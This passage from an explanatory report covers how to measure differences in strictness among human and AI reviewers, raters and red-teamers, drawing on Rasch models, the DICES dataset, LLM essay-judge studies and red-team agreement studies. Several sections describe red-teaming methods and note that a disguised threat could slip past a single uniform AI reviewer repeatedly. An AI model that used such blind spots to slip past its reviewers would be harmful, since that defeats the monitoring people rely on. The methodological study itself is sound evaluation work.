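Public pressure can also make reviewers stricter without making them noticeably better at preventing misconduct. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct hardly changed, and release decisions soon returned to normal.

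### Finding out which verdicts were right

Later outcomes are the cheapest source of answers, because the company doesn't have to pay anyone to judge the cases again. But they can take months to appear, and the company never learns about some of them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that even for defendants on bail, police don't learn of every crime, and the number they record depends partly on their resources. Outcomes may also be the wrong measure. If a policy bans threats, flagging a threat is correct even if the user would never have carried it out. Red-team transcripts have no later outcomes, because the attacks are staged.

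Expert re-review can provide answers for both flagged and cleared cases. The experts should read a random sample of each reviewer's cases without seeing the original verdicts. The main difficulty is that missed problems are rare among cleared cases. Only 40 of A's 760 cleared conversations are real problems, so a random sample of 100 of them would contain about five. The estimate of A's misses could easily be anywhere from 7 to 73. Even if we knew exactly how many problems A caught, that would put the estimated hit rate anywhere from 69% to 96%.

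Experts also have their own thresholds and make their own mistakes. If they wrongly flag 5% of harmless conversations, they will flag 36 of the 720 harmless ones that A cleared, and A will appear to have missed 76 problems instead of 40.

The company can instead plant cases with known answers in the queue, including as many problems as it needs, and measure the hit rate and false-alarm rate directly. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test five AI models that checked another AI's restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation was either correct or broke exactly one of the user's requirements. The models caught more than 99% of the errors, but they also rejected many correct recommendations. One model's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% as the recommending AI described its own checks in more detail. That model would have scored almost perfectly on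 a test with only incorrect recommendations.

However, the evidence that exposed each error was always visible, so we can learn little from the experiment about errors that are harder to find. Planted cases for human reviewers have the same weakness. Every reviewer will catch an obvious invented bomb plot, so the company will learn nothing about who would notice a subtle one. Using real cases that experts have settled makes the test more realistic, but it may leave out the ambiguous cases on which reviewers differ most.

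Known answers also reflect the threshold of whoever wrote them. In *Eye of Judgement* (2025), a project to evaluate Russian-language models, supervisors wrote reference answers and tested raters against them before the main work. Raters needed a matching score of 0.7 to pass, and a supervisor read their comments whenever a score differed from the reference. This check helps because the rater may have had a good reason to disagree. It is better to report hits and false alarms separately, because a single matching score can't distinguish poor skill from an unusual threshold.

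A few planted cases aren't enough to compare reviewers. With 50 problems and 50 harmless cases for each reviewer, the 95% margin of error for A's d-prime is about 0.6. A test of that size would detect the difference between A and B only about half the time. Using about 100 of each kind would raise the chance of detecting it to 80%. In a very small test, a reviewer may catch every problem, which would make d-prime infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the hits and one case to the total number of problems, so a reviewer who catches 10 out of 10 gets a hit rate of 10.5/11, or about 95%. The false-alarm rate gets the same correction.

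As with double review, reviewers shouldn't be able to tell which cases are part of the test. Planting many problems can change the thresholds the company is trying to measure, because it makes sense to flag more readily when problems are more common. If the company also uses known-answer cases for training, it should keep a separate set for testing, since reviewers may remember the answers.

Combining later outcomes with expert re-review can save a lot of expert time, because outcomes reveal misses and experts can concentrate on the flagged conversations. If experts read 100 of A's 240 flagged conversations, they can estimate that A caught 160 problems, give or take about 22. If later outcomes reveal all 40 misses, A's hit rate works out to between about 78% and 82%. But if outcomes reveal only half of the misses, the company will estimate the hit rate at about 89% when it is really 80%.

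## How much human and AI raters of model outputs differ

Hit rates and false-alarm rates suit cases with a known answer and two possible verdicts, but much of the human judgement used in developing AI has neither. For example, raters score a chatbot's answer from 1 to 7 for accuracy or helpfulness, nobody knows the true score, and developers compare systems by their average scores. Essay marking has the same difficulty, and exam researchers have a standard way to separate the quality of the work from the harshness of the marker.

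### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model takes its name from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It predicts each score from the output, the criterion, the rater and the steps of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply it to AI in this form:

log-odds of score k rather than k − 1 = quality of the output − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for score k

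All the terms are in log-odds, and one unit is called a logit. Suppose a rater scores the accuracy of a summary as 1 (poor), 2 (fair), 3 (good) or 4 (excellent). For the choice between "good" and "fair", the terms might be:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | How good the summary is, whoever scores it | 2.0 |
| Difficulty | How hard it is to score well on accuracy, compared with other criteria | 0.5 |
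| Severity | How harshly this rater scores everything | 0 |
| Threshold | How big a step it is from "fair" to "good" | 0.5 |

The log-odds are 2.0 − 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 1.0, or odds of 2.7 to 1. If the rater gives one of these two scores, there is a 73% chance that it is "good". For a colleague with a severity of 1, the log-odds fall to zero and the chance falls to 50%.

If the thresholds for "fair" and "excellent" are −1 and 1.5, the first rater will give summaries like this an average score of 3.2, and the colleague will give them 2.6. In the model, this gap comes from the colleague's severity, so either rater's scores give the same estimate of quality, called a severity-adjusted score. A developer who compares raw averages would think that the colleague had received worse summaries.

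Thresholds can also differ between raters. A rater who avoids both ends of the scale has widely spaced thresholds, perhaps −3 for "fair" and 3 for "excellent", because they give scores away from the middle only to very bad or very good summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measure this habit, called centrality, by the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds.

The model can't separate quality from rater severity unless raters share cases. Suppose Ana scores only system X and gives it an average of 6, while Ben scores only system Y and gives it an average of 4. X may be better, or Ben may be harsher. If we add 1 to Ben's severity and 1 to the quality of everything he scored, the model's predictions stay the same, so more data of this kind can't distinguish the two explanations.

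If Ana and Ben score some of the same outputs, the gap between their scores on those outputs shows who is harsher. If Ben also shares some outputs with Chloe, we can compare Ana with Chloe even though they have none in common. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per output, but warn that this doesn't help if two groups of raters never score the same outputs. Random assignment can also make raters comparable, because it gives them all outputs of about the same average quality.

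The meaning of "severity" depends on the direction of the scale. If a high score means a good output, a severe rater finds more faults. But if a high score means a harmful output, a rater who rarely finds harm gets a high severity value from the same formula, even though that rater would count as lenient in a leniency study. It is safest to check which end of the scale is bad and then describe raters by how readily they flag outputs.

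### Re-ranking OpenAI's summarisation systems

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model to ratings from OpenAI's 2020 research on training models with human feedback. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of 639 news articles from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models, human writers and a baseline that copied the article's first three sentences.

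Of the summaries, 371 had ratings from at least two people. The raters' agreement, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. They gave identical accuracy scores 68.5% of the time and differed by at least two points 22.6% of the time. Kappa was low partly because raters gave so many 7s, which makes agreement by chance more likely.

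Three raters were consistently lenient and three tended to be severe. One of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale much more than the others.

T5, which had learned from human-written summaries of similar articles, had the highest raw average of the language models. A model with similar training came second, and one trained with human feedback came third. After the adjustment for rater severity and centrality, two models trained with human feedback moved above all the other models and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked good only because lenient raters scored them.

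There are three reasons to doubt this explanation. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so a rater who was harsh on everything would have lowered every system's average by about the same amount. A simpler statistical model without rater terms had already moved the human-feedback model from third place to second, so part of the change came from converting the scores to a new scale. The researchers also fitted the Rasch model to each system separately, so a quality of 1 logit may not mean the same thing for every system. They could not estimate a version that covered all the systems together.

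Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe their results as a proof of concept and want a larger set of ratings to confirm them. Many summaries had only one rater, and four criteria are too few to check the model's assumptions thoroughly.

Developers can avoid much of the problem by having each rater score every system's answer to the same prompt, because a rater's general severity then cancels out of the comparison. Adjusting for severity matters more when different people score different systems, for example when a new team tests a new model a year after a different team tested the old one.

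Subtracting one number for each rater may also be too simple. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Nuanced Safety in Generative AI*, note that people often use scales in ways that violate the assumptions behind such corrections. They propose a check for harm ratings from 0 to 4 that doesn't need a Rasch model. Experts following strict guidelines label each item safe or unsafe, and the analyst checks whether the share of unsafe items rises with each step of a rater's scores.

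For example, experts might find that 10% of the items a rater scored 1 are unsafe, along with 30% of those scored 2 and 60% of those scored 3. This rater's scores are informative about harm, even if the rater never uses 4. If the shares were 10%, 60% and 30%, the rater would be putting items in the wrong order, and adjusting for severity could not fix that.

### Groups and individuals in DICES

DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) is a public dataset of safety ratings that different people gave the same AI conversations. In one part of it, people tried to provoke Google's LaMDA chatbot into unsafe replies, and each rater in a varied pool then judged all 350 conversations. Because every rater saw the same cases, the differences between their flag rates come from the raters themselves, and random assignment isn't needed.

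Across 36,400 judgements by 104 raters, Asian raters found 39.1% of conversations unsafe, compared with 28.7% for White raters and 33.9% for everyone else. The gap between Asian and White raters was statistically significant (p = 0.025), but the gap between Asian raters and everyone else fell just short of significance (p = 0.059). Age and gender made little difference.

The 10-point gap is between group averages, and two individuals from the same group can differ much more. In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to five randomly chosen raters' ratings of 100 of the conversations. The raters had answered "no", "unsure" or "yes" to six questions about problems such as harmful content, bias and misinformation.

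The five raters spanned 2.49 logits in how readily they found harm. If the rater who found harm most readily had a 50% chance of choosing the higher of two adjacent ratings, the one who found it least readily would have an 8% chance. Niu and colleagues call the second person the "most severe" rater, although that person's scores were consistently close to zero, meaning almost no harm.

Pairs of raters gave identical answers 28% to 63% of the time. Each rater applied their own standards fairly consistently, so carelessness doesn't explain the disagreement.

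No one appears to have published the individual spread for all 104 raters, but we can estimate it roughly in two ways. The range among five people is about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so a range of 2.49 logits suggests a standard deviation of about 1.1. The other estimate uses the comparison between groups. The gap between the 25 White and 21 Asian raters was 1.05 logits, with a standard error of 0.47. If that error came entirely from differences between individuals within each group, then:

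0.47 = individual standard deviation × √(1/25 + 1/21)

This gives a standard deviation in strictness between raters of about 1.6 logits. The true figure is probably a little lower, because other kinds of chance variation add to the error. If it is 1.5, and an average rater has a 30% chance of flagging a conversation, a rater one standard deviation stricter would have a 66% chance of flagging it, and one equally far in the lenient direction would have a 9% chance. By this rough calculation, the three racial groups account for only about 5% of the variance in strictness between raters. Balancing a team by race may be worthwhile for other reasons, but verdicts would still depend heavily on which individuals were chosen.

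In simulations that drew teams from the DICES raters, average reliability rose from 62% for teams of three to 70% for teams of ten. More diverse teams were also more reliable, but they tended to be larger, so the simulations don't show that diversity itself made the difference.

Raters' agreement also depended on the question, which a single severity figure does not show. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Niu and colleagues found agreement of 0.62 on whether the chatbot had expressed a political affiliation, but only 0.03 on whether it had broken policy guidelines. They suggest that disagreement in DICES may reflect legitimate differences in how people see harm. That is a good reason to preserve disagreement when surveying public opinion, but it is less reassuring for the policy question, which is the closest to a company reviewer's job and should depend least on personal views.

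### Separating the item, the person and the moment

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide the variation in people's labels into four parts:

| Source of variation | Example |
|---|---|
| Item | An ambiguous claim about coffee and depression is hard for anyone to label |
| Annotator | Someone without medical knowledge keeps mislabelling a true claim about vitamin D |
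| Situation | A distracted annotator mislabels a fact about Venus that they got right earlier |
| Fit between annotator and item | One annotator always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive, and another never does |

Kahneman and his co-authors call rating differences caused by the situation occasion noise, and those caused by the fit between annotator and item stable pattern noise. A general tendency to be strict counts as a difference between annotators.

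Chew and colleagues estimated the parts using 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators judged whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first and explained their answers. Two months later, the same four judged whether each answer and explanation made sense, without being told who had written it.

Whether errors vary more between items or between annotators depends on how an error is defined. When an error is a departure from the consensus, the variation was largest between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 logits), followed by annotators (0.30) and rounds (0.22). When an error is an answer that the annotator who gave it later rejected, the standard deviation was 1.19 logits between annotators and only 0.05 between items.

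The approvals in the second round are the closest match to a review queue. They depended much more on who checked an answer than on who wrote it. The standard deviation was 1.08 logits between the people checking the answers and 0.13 between the people who had written them.

The particular pairing of writer and checker added variation with a standard deviation of 0.48, which Chew and colleagues take as a sign that some people understand each other's reasoning better. However, the 16 pairings included each annotator checking their own answers, so part of this figure may come from people agreeing with themselves. These estimates are all rough because they rest on four people and one task. A safety team would need to run the same design on its own cases, with more reviewers.

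### Nine AI models on a human scale

AI models also differ in strictness, so giving every case to one model would make verdicts depend on which model was chosen instead of which person was on duty.

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) measured nine AI models on a hate speech scale that other researchers had built from human ratings. For that scale, 11,143 people had rated 50,070 social media comments. They answered ten questions about each comment, ranging from whether it was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol kept the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties fixed at their human values, then used 70 comments with more than 200 human ratings each to estimate how readily each model flagged comments.

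All nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, flagged more readily than the median human rater. Averaging their ratings would therefore not reproduce the human standard, though flagging more readily isn't necessarily a mistake. In a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less readily (a correlation of 0.52), so the gap may be smaller for models released since.

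The gap also depended on the question. Given their overall strictness, the models were more likely than expected to apply the general label "hate speech", but less likely than expected to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. After reading examples, Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models interpret the questions about extreme content more literally than people do.

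Strictness also varied with the target of the comment. Every model flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. Correcting only a model's overall strictness would leave these differences in place.

Reversing the order of the ten questions, which should not matter, made the four least capable models significantly less likely to choose the more hateful answers. The change was largest for GPT-OSS 120B, enough to lower a 50% chance to 35%.

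The models were better at ranking comments. A scale built only from AI ratings ordered the comments much as the human scale did, with a correlation of 0.92. The study used one mostly English dataset. It collected only one answer per model for each comment, so it can't show how much the models' ratings vary from run to run.

### How much the choice of model and version matters

Twelve AI models that scored the same 977 essays differed by up to 219 points in their average scores on a 1,000-point scale (Sunkavalli, 2026, *LLM Judges as Raters*). The essays were practice answers for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and each model scored every essay three times. The most lenient model, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them.

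All twelve models had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Many companies choose their AI rater by correlation, which doesn't measure how strict the rater is.

The AI models differed from each other much more than the human raters did. On four sets of English essays, two human raters differed by at most 1% of the score range on average, while the harshest and most lenient AI models differed by 15–33%. Comparing the extremes of eleven models with a single pair of people exaggerates the contrast, but the standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times as large for the models. The people had also trained to use the scale, whereas the models were given only written instructions.

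New versions of a model can be much stricter or more lenient than old ones:

| Change of version | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a company updated its rater from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, the work it rates would immediately appear 133 points worse. A human team's standards usually change more gradually, as people join and leave. Keeping the old version isn't always possible. For example, the provider withdrew access to Sonnet 4 during the study.

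A company can catch most of these shifts by scoring a fixed set of essays with both versions. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift reliably took about 100 essays.

Correcting a model's strictness helps but leaves many errors. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on their human scores but failed on Nova Lite's. Sunkavalli estimated the model's average error from 100 essays with human scores and subtracted it from the model's scores for the rest. Wrongful fails fell to 10% of essays, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%, so the model and the human scores still disagreed on whether about a quarter of the essays passed. Some of these disagreements may be due to errors in the human scores, which came from essay-marking websites and weren't checked by a second rater.

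An AI reviewer's verdicts depend on its instructions as well as on the model. In *The Patent Lottery* (2026), Jang, Zidny and colleagues gave a single AI model 14 examiner profiles, with numbers for traits such as strictness and seniority, and had it decide the same 100 patent cases under each profile. The share of favourable decisions ranged from 7% for the strictest type of profile to 99.5% for the most lenient, about as wide as the range among San Francisco's immigration judges.

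Raising only the strictness number, from 0.50 to 0.85, cut favourable decisions from 41.6% to 8.0%. Some drop was expected, because the instructions told strict examiners to resolve doubts by rejecting the application, but its size shows how much an AI reviewer's strictness can depend on the prompt. A prompt is easier to record and change than a person's standards.

Rewording the scoring instructions can change how models compare in harshness, even when nobody intends to change the standard. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the English instructions, the models' order from lenient to harsh changed considerably, though it stayed almost the same when he paraphrased the Portuguese ones.

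### Asking the same model again

An AI model can also give different verdicts on the same case with the same prompt, because its output is normally partly random. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three models three times each on the same cases. One task was to decide whether a summary was consistent with its source article. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, agreement between a model's own runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3.

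The models were less consistent when choosing the better of two chatbot conversations. Even Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

Some newer models give much more consistent verdicts, at least on simpler tasks. When Chen and colleagues had AI models check restaurant recommendations, two Claude Opus models changed their verdicts between runs in about 1% of cases, while MiniMax M2.5 did so in 16.8%.

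Users can make many models' verdicts more repeatable by turning off random word choice. Haldar and Hockenmaier warn that this reduces agreement with human labels, but it lowered accuracy on the summaries by only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no more than the usual variation between runs. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

Repetition has limited benefits because it can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. Sunkavalli's results for the Brazilian essays make it possible to compare the sources of variation:

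| Source of variation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| General strictness of the model | 64 points |
| The model's own view of a particular essay | 59 points |
| Random variation between runs | 43 points |

Averaging many runs of one model removes only the 43 points. The score becomes more stable, but it may be just as far from the score the essay deserves.

### Uniform verdicts, recurring mistakes

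Using one AI model makes verdicts more uniform. Two scores for the same essay would typically differ by 139 points if a company picked one of the twelve models at random each time, but by 61 if it used the same model both times. One AI reviewer would therefore be more likely than a mixture to treat two users who wrote equally ambiguous stories the same way.

A consistent rater is especially useful for comparisons. If an AI rater is 100 points too harsh on two chatbots, it can still show correctly which is better. This stops working if the rater is harsher on one chatbot's style or subject matter, or if the rater's version changes between the two tests. Consistency also doesn't help with decisions that use a fixed cut-off, such as whether to close an account, because the 100-point error doesn't cancel out.

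When reviewers all judge alike, the same mistake can affect every similar case in the queue. Suppose a certain way of disguising a threat gets past 6 of a team's 20 human reviewers. With random assignment, about 30% of these threats get through, and reviewers catch the other 70%, which alerts the company to the trick. A single AI reviewer may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. If it misses them, anyone who discovers the trick can keep using it.

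Adding more AI models gives limited protection against rating errors, because their errors can be in the same direction. Eleven of the twelve models scored the essays lower than the human average, and the average of all twelve was still 88 points below it.

Recurring mistakes are also hard to notice. When two people review the same case, their disagreement can reveal a problem, but a consistent AI model will give the same verdict each time, whether it is right or wrong. The two Claude Opus models in Chen and colleagues' experiment almost never changed their verdicts, yet they rejected 22% to 37% of correct recommendations when the reviews they had to check didn't name the restaurant.

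A model's stated confidence may not help either. In the same experiment, one Qwen model reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. A company that sent only low-confidence verdicts to people would have missed nearly all of that model's mistakes. To find them, it would also need people to review a random sample of the confident verdicts.

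## Red-teamers and incident reviewers

A red-teaming result depends on both the tester, who tries to make the model misbehave, and the reviewer, who reads the transcript and decides whether the attempt worked. A model can have a low rate of successful attacks because it is safe, because its testers were weak or because its reviewers were lenient.

Measuring differences between reviewers is fairly simple, because several of them can judge the same transcript. This method, called repeated rating, doesn't need random assignment. Testers each produce their own transcripts, so to compare them fairly, a company has to give them comparable models and tasks, preferably by random assignment.

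### Separating the tester from the reviewer

Suppose Dana and Eli each make 100 attacks on the same model, and two reviewers, Farah and Gus, both read all 200 transcripts. The table shows the share they count as successful:

| | Farah | Gus |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's attacks | 40% | 30% |
| Eli's attacks | 20% | 10% |

Dana's success rate is 20 percentage points higher than Eli's, whichever reviewer reads the transcripts. Farah's reviews give a success rate 10 points higher than Gus's, whichever tester made the attacks. If Farah had read only Dana's transcripts and Gus only Eli's, the gap between the testers would have looked like 30 points. If the reviewers had swapped, it would have looked like 10.

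A crossed design avoids the problem by having each reviewer read transcripts from many testers. A company could compare two models like this:

1. Twelve testers attack each model ten times, in random order, without knowing which model they are talking to.
2. A computer randomly picks the kind of harm to aim for in each attack, so that no tester gets only the easy ones.
3. The computer sends each of the 240 transcripts to two of eight reviewers, chosen at random. They don't see who made the attack, which model answered or what the other reviewer decided.
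4. Testers record whether they think they succeeded, but the company keeps these opinions out of the success rate.

Each reviewer reads about 60 transcripts. An analyst can then estimate:

log-odds of success = average + effect of the model + effect of the tester + effect of the reviewer

This is close to the Rasch model, with an extra term for the tester. Further terms can show whether a tester is unusually good against one of the AI models, or whether a reviewer is strict about only one kind of harm.

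The number of testers limits how precise the results can be. Suppose testers' true success rates against a model have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average for five testers will typically be about 4.5 points (10/√5) away from the average for all possible testers, even if each of the five makes thousands of attacks. With twelve testers, the error is about 2.9 points. When two models are compared, having the same people attack both makes the comparison much more precise, because their general ability cancels out.

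### What one team finds and another misses

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 American crowdworkers make 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's early models. They assigned workers to models at random and didn't tell them which model they had. However, the workers chose their own topics, so a worker's results reflected that choice as well as skill.

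Ganguli and colleagues estimated how effective each tester was after accounting for the model and for how harmful the tester's stated plan was. Some testers were particularly effective. The researchers plotted the estimates but gave no single figure for the spread. Adjusting for differences between testers didn't change their main conclusions about which models were safer.

An automatic scorer rated every answer, so lenient reviewers can't explain the differences between testers. But the scorer was trained to recognize harm using the testers' own choices between pairs of answers. About 50 workers made around 80% of all the attacks, so their opinions probably had a large influence on the scorer.

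The uneven workload also makes the average success rate less precise than the team's size suggests. If 50 people made 80% of the attacks and the other 274 made the rest, the average is no more precise than one from about 77 equally active testers.

The random assignment was also limited because two of the four types of model relied on data from earlier attacks. Workers who took part only at the beginning can't have been assigned those models. As with a review queue, the fairest comparisons are between people who worked in the same period.

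A success rate covers only the kinds of harm that red-teamers tried to cause. Anthropic's staff tested the models informally and found a successful type of attack that was missing from the crowdworkers' data. The researchers also saw no attempts to make the models write harmful code, although the models' training data included code.

Different red-teaming projects can focus on very different harms. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) compared samples of up to 4,000 conversations from Anthropic's study, a public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023 and their own project at Google DeepMind. Requests for help with malicious acts made up 21% of the Anthropic sample and 1% of the contest sample. A group of conversations mostly about passwords and account security made up 12% of the contest sample and 0.2% of the Anthropic sample. The projects also used different instructions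 and models, so we can't tell how much of this difference came from the testers.

### Did the attack work?

Ganguli and colleagues also tested whether people agreed on which attacks had succeeded. They randomly sampled 500 attacks on each of two models and had three reviewers read every transcript. The reviewers rated success from 0 to 4, as the testers had done for their own attacks.

Agreement among the four raters, including the tester, was low. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted ratings of 3 or 4 as success and lower ratings as failure. Across the whole study, testers reported success about 35% of the time. If the same share of the sampled attacks succeeded, a kappa of 0.49 means two raters would give opposite verdicts on about 23% of transcripts.

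Leaving out the testers raised kappa to 0.55. One tester and three reviewers form three pairs of reviewers and three pairs of a tester and a reviewer, so kappa between a tester and a reviewer was, by a rough calculation, only about 0.43. Testers seem to have judged their own attacks differently from people who only read them, which is a good reason not to use testers' ratings as the only measure of success.

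These figures come from different reviewers rating the same transcripts, so differences between transcripts can't explain the disagreement. Reviewers could preview a transcript and skip it, so the figures may exclude some of the most disturbing cases. Some disagreement may also have come from reviewers' lack of expertise. Ganguli and colleagues note that someone who knows little about weapons or chemistry can't easily tell whether a dangerous answer is accurate.

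### Matching reviewers and settling disputes

STAR tries to solve this by matching each conversation with people who know the subject. Medical professionals judge conversations about medicine, and fact-checkers judge those about public affairs. If a tester tried to make the model produce hate speech or stereotypes about a group, members of that group judge the result.

Two annotators separately rate each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explain their choice. If their ratings are two or more points apart, a third person reads the conversation and both explanations before giving a verdict. The project keeps all three ratings. In January 2024, 225 testers produced 8,360 conversations, and 286 people judged them.

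The arbitration rule misses some opposite verdicts. If one annotator answers "probably broke the rule" and the other answers "probably didn't", their ratings are only one step apart, so the conversation isn't sent to an arbitrator. A company that needs a yes-or-no answer should send an arbitrator every conversation where the two annotators disagree about whether the rule was broken.

Weidinger and colleagues found that arbitrators usually agreed partly with each annotator and weighed their arguments carefully. But thoughtful explanations don't show that a different arbitrator would have reached the same verdict. To test that, the project would need to have two arbitrators review some disputes separately.

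Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa, was 0.50 for the four answers and 0.47 when the researchers reduced them to yes or no. Both are higher than the 0.32 in Anthropic's study. But the two projects used different conversations and rating scales, so the comparison doesn't show that matching makes people agree more.

The annotators' explanations showed that they interpreted the rules differently. For example, they disagreed on whether a story containing stereotypes promoted them or only described them, whether a disclaimer made an answer acceptable, and who was to blame when a tester had pushed the model into breaking a rule.

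For hate speech, members of the targeted group found a violation in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other annotators (p < 0.01). For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Weidinger and colleagues report a larger overall gap in their text, 45% against 30%, but their tables show 38% or 39% instead of 30%.

Part of these gaps may come from the conversations themselves, because they were not randomly assigned to reviewers. Group members alone judged 59% of the conversations, outsiders alone judged 24%, and both judged 17%. Comparing the two groups on only the 17% that both judged would remove this doubt.

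The tester's identity made less difference. Testers who belonged to the targeted group broke the assigned rule 26% of the time, and other testers 29% (p = 0.30). The instructions were random combinations of a rule, a situation, a level of persistence and, where relevant, a target group, so the two sets of testers had similar tasks. Individual testers may still differ much more than these group averages do.

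STAR also gives an idea of how much time a crossed design would take. Participants spent 1,614 hours attacking and 1,622 hours judging, or nearly 12 minutes on each task per conversation. At that rate, the 240 transcripts in the design above would take about 93 hours in total. Attacks on agents that work for hours would take much longer to review.

### Eight automatic evaluators

Most red-team studies use software to reach the verdict, so the result depends on which software the researchers choose. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

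The researchers then applied eight automatic evaluators from these papers to the same answers from two older models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. One evaluator searched for phrases that models use when they refuse, three were classifiers that detect harmful text, and four used GPT-4o with different prompts. The first author also labelled 1,040 of the answers by hand, half from each model.

According to the human labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3. The eight evaluators' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, and 918 of those were failures. The other 112 were marginal cases and included 39 of the 48 answers the human labelled as successes. The evaluators' agreement on obvious failures therefore did little to help measure how often the attack worked.

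Two evaluators can report similar success rates while counting different answers as successes. The table compares four evaluators with the human labels. The last column shows the share of all 1,040 answers that each evaluator counted as successes. The share under the human labels was 4.6%.

| Evaluator | Successes missed, out of 48 | Other answers counted, out of 992 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
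| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation came closest to the human success rate in this table, but it found only 13 of the 48 successes. It also wrongly counted many failures as successes, and these errors happened to offset the many successes it missed.

The choice of evaluator also changed which model looked safer. The HarmBench classifier found more successful attacks on Llama 2 (4.4%) than on Llama 3 (1.9%), while OpenAI Moderation found fewer on Llama 2 (3.5%) than on Llama 3 (7.7%). Only the OpenAI Moderation gap remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The human labels and the other six evaluators showed little difference between the models.

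Some of this conflict came from different ideas of harm, and some from mistakes. Most of the Llama 3 successes that the HarmBench classifier missed were answers to requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation wrongly counted 34 Llama 3 answers as successful attacks, and 32 of them were refusals, often ones that mentioned bombs or weapons. A company could settle disagreements about harm by defining it more clearly, but counting a refusal as a successful attack is a mistake under any definition.

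The cut-off matters even with the same evaluator. When GPT-4o scored harm from 1 to 5 using one prompt, the success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted and 1.3% if only 5s did.

The evaluators agreed much more on large differences. All eight found a second attack far more effective than the first, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 points depending on the evaluator and the model. A company can probably trust almost any reasonable evaluator to detect a difference that large. To compare two models that both resist nearly every attack, it needs to examine the marginal cases carefully.

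Like Anthropic's agreement test, this comparison uses repeated rating. The human labels are uncertain because they came from one person who couldn't check every factual claim. Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point rather than the truth.

### What kind of incident was it?

Incident reviewers have to decide what happened before they can decide how serious it was. In 2025, an AI system at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and police handcuffed a student. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified this as a loss of rights and freedoms because the student wasn't injured. Another reviewer might reasonably have called it a threat to physical safety.

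Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 incidents involving children and measured agreement between two people on a random 150 of them. For each one, they chose a category of harm and a main cause, called the failure mode. If a report didn't make clear whether harm had fully occurred, they could also flag a plausible worst case.

Two other projects classified technical failures. For *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers used four root causes to sort breakdowns in services that run AI models. They first tested and refined a rulebook, then labelled some incidents a second time as a check. For *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and an engineer at Meta separately sorted failures in measuring AI systems.

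| Study | What people had to decide | Incidents | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluation Blindness* | Class of failure | 20 | kappa 1.00 |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Technical root cause | 31 | kappa 0.89 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Category of harm | 150 | alpha 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Failure mode | 150 | alpha 0.67 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Plausible worst case, yes or no | 150 | kappa 0.58 |

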